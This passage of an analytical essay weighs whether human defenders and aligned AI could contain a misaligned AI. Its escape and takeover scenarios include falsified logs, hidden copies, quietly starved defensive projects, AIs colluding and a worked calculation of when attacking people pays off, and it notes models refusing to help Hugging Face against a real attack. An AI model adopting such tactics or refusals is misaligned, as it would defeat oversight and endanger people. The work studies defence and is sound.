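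Buterin is more optimistic about software than most security experts. A superintelligent program for finding bugs will find plenty if only the attacker has it, but if everyone has one, developers can run it before they release their code, and there should be little left for an attacker to find. Buterin expects some bugs to survive, partly because people struggle to specify what they want a program to do, but not in the small pieces of code that keep people alive. Buterin adds that superintelligence would be much less impressive than the scenario supposes if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code.

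Buterin applies the same reasoning to persuasion. A person arguing alone against a superhuman persuader will probably lose, so each person should have a loyal AI on their own device that is only slightly less capable than the persuader. Taiwan already has a simple tool of this kind, an app that checks messages for scams and rumours. Giving everyone such an AI would take years, but it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions.

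Buterin names three preconditions for this. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run the world's physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences. Buterin thinks the first precondition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all come to rely on one supplier.

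In the same essay, Buterin says that defence is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up, so he is not saying that defenders always win. His claim about the capability gap is compatible with *AI 2027*, which predicts that the gap will be large.

### The scenario's authors answer

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied to the essay almost line by line in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He granted that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, and that real events would be messier than the story. But in the scenario no such rival exists by 2030. The leading AIs and their companies have absorbed, partnered with or crushed their competitors, and every AI that could have designed the sensors and filters is working towards the same misaligned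 goals.

Tom Davidson suggested a way to catch AIs that secretly hold back work on defences. The company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for 50 of their own, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo thought that the AI could openly fund many worthy projects and neglect only the ones that would have stopped it. He thought some employees would suspect the truth but fail to convince enough of their colleagues, because experts disagree about priorities all the time. Davidson's test looks most useful early on, while human experts can still think of good projects that the AI should have listed.

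They also disagreed about how large a lead is too large. Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind would lose, and would have felt better with several American companies within three months of the frontier. Davidson thought six months would matter little, because physical infrastructure takes everyone years to roll out, including the attacker. Both could be right, Kokotajlo about software and Davidson about physical defences. If AI is speeding up research tenfold, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress, which could be decisive in finding software flaws. But five years of progress in designing ultraviolet lamps would hardly matter, because most of the delay comes from installing them in buildings.

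Kokotajlo's other main point was that surviving an attack is different from winning a war. France might make its power grid impossible to hack and still face a huge robot army built by the world's two largest economies. This is a fair criticism of Buterin's defences, which mostly protect people from a sudden attack. However, an AI that commands two superpowers' armies has already escaped all four limits, and it did so by winning the trust of governments. An escaped AI running on rented servers would be far from commanding an army.

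### What the law costs a defender and what it provides

Buterin's defenders can do whatever works, but real ones have to ask permission. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post from 2025, starts from the fact that the owners of a defensive AI that does what they intend are liable for its actions. The attacker can spread to every server it can hack, manipulate people, and hire helpers with money from stolen accounts. The defender may not even be allowed to switch the attacker off. If the attacker is running on a company's computers, the company can let the defender in. Otherwise, the post suggests that only an official police AI might be able to act, and then only if the attacker was breaking the law in a country where that police force has authority.

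If an AI could take over using only legal means, such as contracts, lobbying and good products, lawful defenders would have no grounds for stopping it until it was too late. The post considers more permissive laws for defensive AI, but these laws might themselves threaten the public, and they would be hard to pass before people understood the danger. It also considers handing the defensive AI to the government, for use by the police, the army or the security services. This would give it wider powers, but would also make it much more important that the AI was aligned.

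A defender's restraint cost is the share of its strength that it gives up by keeping to the rules. In return, the law gives defenders substantial advantages, and the post lists money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. An investigator with a warrant can get a suspect's bank records in a day. An engineer who receives a lawful order can disconnect a datacentre, and thousands of other people will help without having to be deceived.

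AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shows how large this advantage might be. The scenario changes *AI 2027* by putting two American rivals only a month behind the leader, OpenBrain. When OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, escapes, it hides on a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud services. Meanwhile, the President uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor with a more trustworthy model, and more than 300,000 automated researchers are soon improving that model. A fugitive AI could not get that much computing power so quickly by hacking.

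If the defenders have 99 units of strength and the attacker has 1, legal restraints that took away 90% of the defenders' strength would still leave them with 9.9. They can probably accept that loss against an attacker that needs months to grow. But following rules also takes time, and a warrant is no use if it arrives after the attack has finished.

### Does winning in one domain win everything?

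Defenders usually hope that if one layer of protection fails, another will hold. The post calls this the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next. It then states a "single domain theorem", which holds that the whole defence fails if the attacker can beat it in just one domain that is enough for a takeover. In the post's example, an AI escapes from training and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. The AI fires the weapon once and threatens to fire again unless people obey.

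The theorem is true by definition. If winning in a domain is enough for a takeover, an attacker that wins there has taken over. Researchers need to test whether winning in any real domain is enough once defenders in the other domains have responded. The answer seems to vary by domain.

An attacker that wins in software might control every networked computer in a country. That would be a disaster, but crews could disconnect power stations and run some of them by hand, and soldiers could walk into datacentres. The attacker would also have given up its secrecy. Because it would still need electricity and repairs, winning in software alone would probably not be enough until machines can maintain themselves.

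A biological attack could kill far more people and would be harder to undo. But it would also kill technicians the attacker depends on, and survivors with working AI would still be looking for the attacker. Threatening to release a disease might serve the attacker better than releasing it. Even so, the AI in the post's example has to do more than strike once. It has to keep control of its weapon while every government on Earth tries to find and disable it, and keep making threats that people believe.

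Persuasion comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. The crews, soldiers and laboratories in the other domains all act on somebody's orders. If the attacker convinces the people who give those orders that there is no threat, or that the defenders' own AI is the real threat, the other layers may never act, even if they are intact. Buterin's modest goal of protecting decision-makers first therefore seems sensible.

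An attacker's chance of taking over depends heavily on whether winning in one domain is enough. The post sorts the contest into six domains, including disease, software and physical defence. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker had a 10% chance of winning in each, and that the chances were independent. If any win were enough, its chance of taking over would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If defenders could use the other domains to reverse four wins out of five, its chance of a lasting win in each domain would fall to 2%, and its chance of taking over to 11%. That is still alarming, and some of the post's own estimates, which it labels speculative, are gloomier. It rates biology as strongly favourable to the attacker today and software as moderately so.

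The post includes a story in which the layers work. A misaligned AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, hides copies of its core processes in ancillary systems, and exploits small flaws to gain low-level access to control systems at partner warehouses. Security software and wider monitoring detect the pattern, and human operators contain it. But the defenders catch LogiCore-7 before it wins in any domain, so the story isn't evidence of whether they would recover from a real defeat.

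### How societies correct an AI that seeks power

Defensive AI protects people only once someone installs it. Buterin concedes that many of the proposed countermeasures may be unrealistic on a short timeline, and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point under Kokotajlo's post. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, there is no AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged. No enemy was preventing companies from building one. This is only one example, though, and companies do repair software quickly when an attack would cost them money. People will probably adopt a defence quickly when they get the benefit themselves and slowly when everyone shares it, as with clean air.

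In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of how a society might catch up. He uses "correction" to mean people noticing an AI gaining power it shouldn't have and stopping it. Weaker systems misbehave first because they are worse at foreseeing that people will catch them, and each failure is a warning. After a bad enough failure, companies recall products, legislatures pass laws and governments sign agreements, so the next system faces stronger opposition. Carlsmith points out that accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power than they might have. A frightening AI failure could make possible a worldwide ban that nobody would have considered a year earlier.

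Carlsmith thinks correction may well be enough to prevent catastrophe, but it could fail in several ways. AI may improve so quickly that there is no time to learn from one failure before the next, and the faster it improves, the more a lead of a few weeks matters. Making a system safe may add expense or reduce its abilities, an "alignment tax" that puts careful companies behind careless ones. People may also fail to solve a problem even as they watch it grow. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

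The warnings may also stop even if the AI's goals have not improved, because a more capable AI is better at telling which attempts people would detect and makes fewer of those. If developers punish a model for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would catch. Defenders could then see several years without warnings, conclude that they had fixed the problem, and relax. Carlsmith's correction works best on an attacker that starts weak and makes its mistakes publicly.

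### Defenders who do not trust their own AI

Even an installed defence is useless if people are afraid to switch it on. For example, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the rival company's model, to test each other for misalignment before Agent-4's final escape. They devise and run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure, correctly, that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already altered its own logs, and it draws attention to the most suspicious things Elara-3 has done, so human scientists can't tell from the results which model to believe. The government shuts down Agent-4 and lets Elara-3 keep running under extreme controls, while China moves ahead with the help of a stolen copy of Agent-4.

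Agent-4 thus widens the capability gap by making the defenders doubt their own AI, without becoming more capable itself. The scenario is fiction, but this method doesn't require superhuman skill. One convincing fake log entry might be enough to make a careful organisation suspend its best model for a week. Defenders can also lose the use of an AI that nobody has tampered with. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when models refused to help it respond to a real attack.

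In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that powerful, well-meaning AIs would fail to stop dangerous ones in many scenarios, partly because of a lack of trust. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve the problem and suggests that only extreme measures might, such as preventing anyone from building AGI or defending the world with friendly AIs that people cannot correct. Using uncorrectable AIs would remove the delay that Wei Dai worried about, but only by removing the need for human approval. If people had misjudged those AIs, they could not fix the mistake.

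### When the defending AI has the same flaw

The reply fails completely if the defenders' AI is misaligned too. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help against a rogue AI, and each model has a 20% chance of being secretly misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five are misaligned is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a single training mistake would affect all five, the probability is 20%. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski feared something close to the second case, because even hundreds of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Carlsmith also notes that safety can be correlated between systems whose makers never coordinate, though this can also help, because a method that works for one company may work for the rest.

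Misaligned AIs needn't share the same goals. Lukas Finnveden, who took part in the same discussion, thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. The AI Futures Project imagines China's leading model and the stolen copy of Agent-4 enforcing such a bargain by combining into one system, with both running throughout it so that neither can betray the other. *AI 2027 Response*, another critique of the original scenario, finds such a bargain implausible when one AI is much stronger than the other and they have so much to negotiate.

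Davidson asked why the AIs would bargain only with each other, when people could also offer them deals and would need only one to inform on the rest. People can back their offer with courts and with contracts they mean to keep. An AI plotting a takeover is already lying and breaking the law, so its partners have less reason to believe its promises. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought such offers worthless because people could neither enforce a deal with a superintelligence nor check that it was keeping its side. Finnveden favoured trying, but doubted that people would offer enough.

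If Davidson is right, following the rules helps defenders even against AIs far more capable than they are, because an informer has to believe that the defenders will pay. Ruthenis's objection is strongest when the informer could take the payment for itself. A model that still depends on other people's chips and electricity can't do that, so defenders should make the offer, and have a reputation for honoring such offers, while the four limits still apply.

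## Models of how large the gap must be

Economists model lawsuits, elections and wars with contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's effort into a chance of winning. In the simplest kind, a side's chance equals its share of the total effort. If one party to a lawsuit spends $3 million and the other spends $1 million, the first has a 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, chance of winning. Real courts don't follow this formula, but anyone who uses such a formula has to state what counts as effort and how much weight each kind gets. Arguments about rogue AI usually leave both vague.

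These functions also define the offence-defence balance precisely, as how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to have an even chance of success. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that quoting a single ratio assumes $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, which is often false. The balance also depends on who the opponents are, according to *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, so a ratio that holds between two armies may not hold between an escaped AI and a police force.

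### A formula for the decisive gap

A toy model can show how ability, resources, hiding and rules combine. It is a made-up illustration, not a published result, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. It uses four quantities:

- g is the attacker's ability relative to the defenders'. If g = 200, an hour of computing achieves as much for the attacker as 200 hours achieve for the defenders.
- s is the attacker's resources relative to the defenders'.
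- k is the share of the attacker's strength left after it pays for staying hidden. The share it loses, 1 − k, is its concealment cost.
- r is the share of the defenders' strength that the rules leave usable, so the restraint cost is 1 − r.

The capability gap, g, is now the ratio A/D rather than the difference A − D, because a ratio can be meaningfully multiplied by resources. If an attacker scores 300 and the defenders score 290, g is only 1.03.

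The attacker's strength is g × s × k and the defenders' strength is r. The attacker's chance of winning is therefore

P = gsk / (gsk + r)

This is 50% when gsk = r, so the decisive gap is g = r/(k × s).

Suppose the attacker has 1% of the defenders' resources (s = 0.01), hiding leaves it a quarter of its strength (k = 0.25), and the rules leave the defenders half of theirs (r = 0.5). The decisive gap is then 0.5/(0.25 × 0.01) = 200. If the defenders drop their rules, r rises to 1 and the decisive gap rises to 400. Following the rules therefore changes which side is favoured only when g is between 200 and 400. The defenders are favoured below that range and the attacker above it, whether or not the defenders follow their rules.

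A more capable attacker might learn to work at full strength without anyone noticing. Then k = 1, and the band falls to 50–100. The objection that ability removes the limits is partly right here, since losing one limit makes the attacker four times as dangerous. But the attacker still has only 1% of the resources and needs to be 50 times as able to make up for that.

Between 200 and 400, the rules affect the attacker's chance of winning but don't decide the outcome, because the contest involves so much luck. They make the most difference at g = 283, the geometric mean of 200 and 400, where the attacker's chance is 59% if the defenders keep the rules and 41% if they drop them. The rules also matter a little outside the band. At g = 20, the attacker wins 9% of the time if the defenders keep the rules and 5% if they don't. If the contest involved less luck, the attacker's chance would rise more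 steeply with g. For example, raising each side's strength to the fifth power before comparing them leaves the band at 200–400, but the attacker's chance at g = 283 becomes 85% with the rules and 15% without.

An AI might attack at worse than even odds or wait for much better ones, depending on how much it values carrying on without attacking. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) analyses when an AI that might face shutdown would choose to confront people, but assumes for simplicity that a confrontation always succeeds. The toy model allows for failure. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and carrying on quietly at 80. It should attack only when its chance of success exceeds 80%, which requires a g of 800. If it expects people to shut it down soon, and so values carrying on at only 10, it should attack at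 any chance above 10%, which requires a g of about 22. Such an AI might therefore attack long before it had a good chance of winning.

### Turning the gap into months

The gap g is easier to judge as a lead in time. Suppose that effective ability, meaning what a given amount of computing can achieve, grows tenfold a year. A lead of L years then gives g = 10ᴸ, so L is the base-10 logarithm of g. A gap of 200 is a lead of 2.3 years, or about 28 months, and a gap of 50 is a lead of about 20 months.

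| Assumptions | Decisive gap, rules kept | Decisive gap, rules dropped | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.01, k = 0.25, r = 0.5 | 200 | 400 | 28 to 31 |
| Hiding costs nothing (k = 1) | 50 | 100 | 20 to 24 |
| Rules cost 90% of strength (r = 0.1) | 40 | 400 | 19 to 31 |
| Attacker has a tenth of the resources (s = 0.1) | 20 | 40 | 16 to 19 |

Each row after the first changes one assumption and keeps the others. Whatever the other numbers are, rules that halve the defenders' strength set them back the equivalent of 3.6 months, and rules that take away 90% of it set them back the equivalent of a year.

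Daniel Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs only six months behind would lose to an AI that already runs much of a leading company. At tenfold growth, six months is a g of just 3.2. That looks far too small for a fugitive AI on rented servers, but it could be decisive for one with a company's datacentres. If such an AI doesn't need to hide its work (k = 1) and the rules still halve the defenders' strength, a g of 3.2 gives it even odds once it has 16% of the defenders' resources.

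The growth rate is a guess, and the time a gap takes to open depends heavily on it. If effective ability grew threefold a year, a gap of 200 would take 58 months to open. If it grew a hundredfold a year, the same gap would take 14 months. It is also easy to get s wrong, because it should compare the attacker's resources with those the defenders actually commit. The rogue operation in Hjalmar Wijk's example had 160 chips. If defenders assigned 100,000 chips to finding and fighting it, s would be 0.0016 and the decisive gap would be 1,250. If they assigned only 1,600 chips because nobody thought the matter urgent, the decisive gap would be 20.

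### When numbers count twice

In the toy model, quality makes up for quantity at a constant rate, so a side with half the numbers needs to be twice as good. But in some kinds of fighting, it needs to be four times as good. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out why during the First World War.

When soldiers fight in a line with swords, each faces one opponent at a time. The spare soldiers on the larger side wait their turn, so a side's strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers. This is Lanchester's linear law. With rifles, every soldier can fire at any enemy in sight. An army of 200 facing an army of 100 fires twice as many shots and spreads the shots it receives over twice as many people. Because numbers help in both ways, a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The smaller army would need soldiers four times as deadly to make the fight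 even.

If the defenders' advantage worked like this, the decisive gap of 200 would become 200², or 40,000. At tenfold annual growth, that is a lead of more than four and a half years. The squaring assumes that hiding and rules weaken each side by reducing the numbers it can bring to the fight. Dropping the rules would raise the gap to 160,000.

Which law fits a rogue AI depends largely on whether the defenders can find it. The square law needs the larger side to bring all its forces to bear, and a hundred thousand defensive AIs can't do that to an attacker whose location they don't know. A hidden attacker can choose small fights, one bank or one server at a time, and keep the contest closer to the linear law. Secrecy then helps the attacker more than k alone indicates. If the attacker stopped hiding and regained its full strength, its decisive gap under the linear law would fall from 200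 to 50. But if coming into the open also brought the square law into force, the gap would rise to 50², or 2,500. Exposure would then turn an attacker with a g of 1,000 from the favourite into a clear underdog.

The laws are rough even for armies. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the square law describes aimed fire, while linear laws describe both ancient hand weapons and modern indirect fire. The classical equations leave out reinforcements and chance, and simulations based on them have matched particular historical battles poorly. Nobody has shown that contests between AIs obey either law, so 40,000 isn't a better estimate than 200. But the answer could change by a factor of hundreds depending on which law applies, without any change in who has the better AI.

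### Why growth helps attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in many contests the outcome changes substantially as both sides invest more, which tends to favour the attacker at first and the defender later. The toy model doesn't capture this, because doubling both sides' resources has no effect in it.

The simplest case is an invasion in which the two armies are equal in size. The defender must guard ten points along a border without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker needs to outnumber the defenders at a point by two to one to break through. Call the largest force that can usefully fight at one point one unit. If each army has one unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of a unit, and gets 0.8 of a unit through. If each has three units, the attacker sends one unit to each of three points and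 gets 1.2 units through in total. If each has five, the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker can use only one unit at any point, and nothing gets through.

The same pattern appears in the search for software flaws, where AI already matters. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The chance that the attacker has found a particular flaw and the defender has missed it is p(1 − p), so the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰⁰.

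| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance the attacker holds an unpatched flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 99% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

The attacker usually finds nothing when both sides search badly, but almost always finds a flaw the defender missed when both search moderately well. The attacker's chances fall only when the defender finds nearly every flaw. Even if each side finds 99% of the flaws, the attacker still has a better than even chance of finding one the defender missed.

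When the attacker finds nearly every flaw, even a small gap in thoroughness can leave the defender badly exposed. If the attacker finds 99.9% of the flaws and the defender finds 90%, the attacker is almost certain to find one that the defender missed, although its search is only 1.11 times as thorough. But if the defender finds 99.9%, an attacker that finds all 100 flaws has only about a 10% chance of finding one the defender missed. Greater capability wouldn't raise that chance, because the attacker has already found every flaw. For software, then, a defender's absolute thoroughness can matter more than the capability gap.

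Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a similar pattern wherever a defender can cover every route an attacker might take and that coverage is enough to stop the attack. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, ten interceptors fired at ten missiles let one through on average, and a thousand fired at a thousand let a hundred through. Interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to form a solid wall, so the attacker keeps benefiting as both arsenals grow. Swarms of defensive drones might be able to form such a wall, since drones can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

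The quality of the defenders may matter more than their number. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one drone swarm attacking another and varied the range of the defenders' weapons. When that range fell below a critical value, the attacking swarm was as effective as one 10 to 100 times larger. The result comes from one simulated scenario, but it is some evidence against any formula in which a small shortfall in ability has only a small effect.

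### Flaws that never run out

The 100-flaw example assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the contest lasts one round. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that relaxing the first assumption helps the defender. If both sides use similar AI, they'll tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can repair those. A company whose model has escaped by copying itself could benefit, because it can search its own systems with the same model.

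The second assumption favors the defender. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that defenders eventually cover every attack on a fixed, finite list, provided that testing always has some chance of finding each remaining attack, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If the list has 100 attacks and each round of testing has at least a 5% chance of finding any given one, 139 rounds are enough for a 90% chance of covering them all. But AI systems become open to new attacks as they accept longer conversations and use more tools. If the list keeps growing, defenders can eventually cover each attack and still face at least one uncovered attack every day.

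Organisations also have to fix the flaws that AI finds. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models organisations that keep introducing flaws and have limited capacity to fix them. If AI finds flaws faster than staff can fix them, a backlog builds up, and overloaded staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones. In a simulation of 260 connected systems with discovery running at eight times its normal rate, the risk score was 0.66 with repair capacity doubled, 0.83 with the links between systems weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both. Faghani's abstract suggests that separating systems can help more than faster repair in networks with central hubs, but in this simulation, which used such a network, faster repair helped more.

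*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reaches a similar view of the bottleneck from public data, including work on the Firefox browser with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. As flaws become easier to find, the scarce resource becomes the people who review and release repairs. Rules and human approval are likely to hurt defenders most at this stage. A defender that has found 99.9% of its flaws but approved repairs for only 90% is in the same position as one that found only 90%. Organisations that are slow to update are even worse off. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), more flaws are already available than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so an attacker with more capacity doesn't need to find new ones.

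Two papers from overlapping teams seem to disagree about what happens when AI speeds up attack and defence equally. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) made both four times as fast and found that the typical number of open flaws stayed the same. The number grew sharply only when attackers had AI and defenders did not. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) doubled the speed of both and found that a stable defence collapsed.

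In the second model, an open flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers, while others exploit the flaw and leave. The defence stays stable only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than their spare capacity lets them patch. At the start, attacker growth is 0.15, discovery is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, so both defensive rates exceed attacker growth, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average. After the doubling, discovery rises to 0.50 and spare patching capacity to 1.20, but attacker growth rises to 0.55, which is faster than discovery. Most flaws are still exploited a finite number of times, but the average becomes infinite because the few that stay hidden longest attract so many attackers.

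The papers reach different results because they speed up different things. Yun and colleagues also quadrupled the rate at which new flaws appear, so everything in their model happened four times as fast and the balance stayed the same. Cosandal and colleagues doubled the rate at which attackers arrive but kept fixed the rate at which they finish and leave, so the attackers' net growth more than tripled. If every rate in the second model had doubled, the average would have stayed at 34. The collapse therefore comes partly from the setup, but the setup is plausible because AI will speed up some steps much more than others. When the slow step is getting a human's approval, two sides with equally capable AI won't move at the same speed.

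### Ability can change the other numbers

The toy model treats g, s, k and r as separate, although a capable attacker would use its ability to change the others. It could raise s by stealing computing power, or raise g by tricking an organisation into suspending its best model. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) builds this into a contest success function for cyberattacks. The attacker's AI strengthens its attacks and also makes the defender's tools less effective, for example by evading a good detector or flooding analysts with false alarms. The more defences there are, the more the attacker gains from undermining them.

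Bono nevertheless finds that, under fairly mild conditions, the race settles at a single steady level of investment on each side. This is partly because the technology in Bono's model doesn't change, whereas real AI has been changing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lets each side's capability accumulate over time and reaches a more pessimistic result, in which the attacker's advantage in causing system-wide damage compounds.

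Bono's most useful result for defenders is that sharing warnings between systems can remove the disadvantage of having many systems to guard. Suppose a defender guards 100 systems and has a fixed capacity to process alerts. If a warning on one system is no help on the others, the attacker's relative advantage is 100 times what it would be with one system. If every warning helps equally on all of them, the number of systems makes no difference. If a warning is a tenth as useful on other systems as on the one where it was raised, the factor falls from 100 to about 9. Lawful defenders can share warnings openly with other organisations, but Bono expects them to share too little, because each organisation bears the full burden of its own contribution while the benefit is spread among all of them.

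Sharing would also lower k. Elaborate attacks are easier to notice than simple ones because they touch many systems and leave traces that defenders can connect. Bono argues that good enough sharing would push attackers back to simpler, weaker attacks, though an attacker with a great deal at stake would simplify its methods without giving up. Bono assumes that complex attacks are worthwhile when defenders connect none of the traces and stop being worthwhile when they connect enough, so the argument explains how such deterrence could work but doesn't show that it would.

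The AI's dependence on people may matter more than any of this. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI as bargaining over resources rather than fighting. With an AI that cares nothing for them, people can stay as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need to do so. Their leverage is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without them, plus the damage they could do to it as a fraction of what it could produce at full strength.

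Suppose people need 20% of the resources. If the AI would lose 60% of its output without human workers, and people could destroy another 5%, their leverage is 65% and a tolerable deal is possible. If robots cut the loss from missing workers to 10%, people's leverage is 15% and no such deal exists. Greater capability alone doesn't change the share of output lost without workers, because an AI that produces ten times as much also loses ten times as much when they leave. It does shrink the share people could destroy, unless their power to do damage grows equally fast. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that more capable AI will also be more independent. Much of the argument depends on that assumption, and forecasts of robot production test it more directly than AI test scores do.

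Mohseni also shows how defenders could lose their AI to the other side quite suddenly. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave 20% of resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing, so the misaligned ones grow faster unless stopped. AI monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take away 80% of what each holds, an average penalty of 40%. That is enough to hold them back while nearly all the monitors are well-behaved. But if the monitors come from the same population, monitoring weakens as more of them become misaligned. Once half of the population is misaligned, the average penalty falls to 20%, which is no longer enough. Beyond that point the misaligned AIs take over, even though no AI has become more capable. Mohseni proposes drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

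### What the models leave out

There is no accepted way to convert test scores into g. A model that scores 90% on a test isn't twice as capable as one that scores 45%, and the flaw example shows that the difference between 90% and 99.9% can matter more than all the progress before it. In principle, researchers could measure g as the number of copies of the weaker model needed to match one copy of the stronger. For sorting through bank records, 200 copies might be enough. But perhaps no number of copies could find an entirely new kind of attack, just as a thousand first-year students may fail to produce a proof that one mathematician finds in an afternoon. In that case g has no finite value for the task, and a hundredfold advantage in chips doesn't make up for the gap. This is the toy model's most serious weakness, because people who expect superintelligence to win have this kind of task in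 mind. If such tasks exist, defenders would need to make sure that no single one of them was enough for victory.

The formula also describes only one contest, while the real danger is a series of them. If eight rogue AIs each attacked independently with a g of 20, a tenth of the decisive gap, each would have a 9% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 53%. If a single success is final, as the single domain theorem assumes, defenders have to win every contest.

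*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies to an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, who took some comfort from the lack of any long-run trend in the rate of deaths from war. It argues that a temporary advantage may be all an AI needs, since a conquered people gains nothing when the balance later shifts back towards defence. The same worry applies to Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Defenders may well be safer once AI has found nearly every flaw, but they must first get through the years when each side finds about half of them.

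## Analogies from crime, conquest and chess

Nobody has measured the numbers in these models for AI, but in many real contests the more skilled side has had fewer resources. Covert groups hide from police forces with far more people and money. In the sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards helped to bring down empires of millions. Chess engines now often beat grandmasters despite starting a rook down. Chess provides by far the best measurements of these examples, but it is the least like a fight with a rogue AI.

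### What hiding costs a covert group

Suppose 20 people are planning a bombing. If every member talks to every other, the group has 190 lines of communication and can settle any question at once. If members pass messages along a chain, the group has only 19 lines, but the average message must cross seven of them, and one arrest in the middle splits the group. If the police have a 0.1% chance each week of noticing any given line, they are almost certain to notice the fully connected group within a year, and have a 63% chance of noticing the chain.

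Criminologists call this the trade-off between efficiency and security. In *The efficiency/security trade-off in criminal networks* (2007), Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit compare the network behind the September 11 attacks with a drug-importing ring in Montreal, and attribute the difference between them largely to time. Drug importers want their money soon and repeatedly, so they keep a core of people in frequent contact and accept the risk. Terrorists can wait years for a single attack, so they can keep members apart, but even they have to meet sometimes. Valdis Krebs, a network analyst who mapped the 19 hijackers from press reports, found that the average distance between any two of them was nearly five steps through their long-standing ties, but less than three once he added the short meetings at which they coordinated.

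A rogue AI might prefer to be as patient as the terrorists, but if it rents its servers, it has to pay for them every month. The need for regular income pushes it to behave more like the drug ring.

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro gives another reason why hiding is difficult in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). Leaders of covert groups can't rely on their members to spend money honestly or to use exactly as much violence as the leaders want. To control them, leaders demand receipts, reports and regular contact, all of which help the police. In one letter, an al-Qaeda commander complained that a subordinate had kept the change from a travel budget and had never given the accountant a voucher.

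Copies of one AI might not need vouchers. If they all want the same outcome in the world, none of them gains by stealing from the others or by informing on them for a lighter sentence, so most of Shapiro's dilemma goes away. Copies can also pass a message down a long chain in seconds, so the secure arrangement delays them little. But copies don't necessarily share an aim. Two copies with different instructions and memories may behave differently, and if each cares about its own survival, they have as much reason to betray one another as burglars do.

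Even perfectly loyal copies would face other difficulties in hiding. Their messages still leave traces, and their human helpers still steal, gossip and panic. Each copy also has to check that defenders haven't seized and altered the copy it is talking to. And the capture of a copy is much more damaging than the capture of a person. Detectives can question a prisoner about only one plot and in one state of mind, but investigators who hold a copy's weights can run it ten thousand times, in any situation they like, and watch what it does. What they learn probably applies to every other copy. So hiding would probably take less effort for a group of copies than for a human gang of the same size, but a single mistake could do the group more harm.

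The analogy with crime is limited because police and criminals are about equally clever. We can learn something from the history of crime about how hiding hampers people, but almost nothing about what happens when one side is far more capable. Criminals also start with advantages that an AI lacks. A smuggler can rent a flat, open a bank account and walk past a policeman without arousing suspicion.

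### How a few hundred Spaniards found an army

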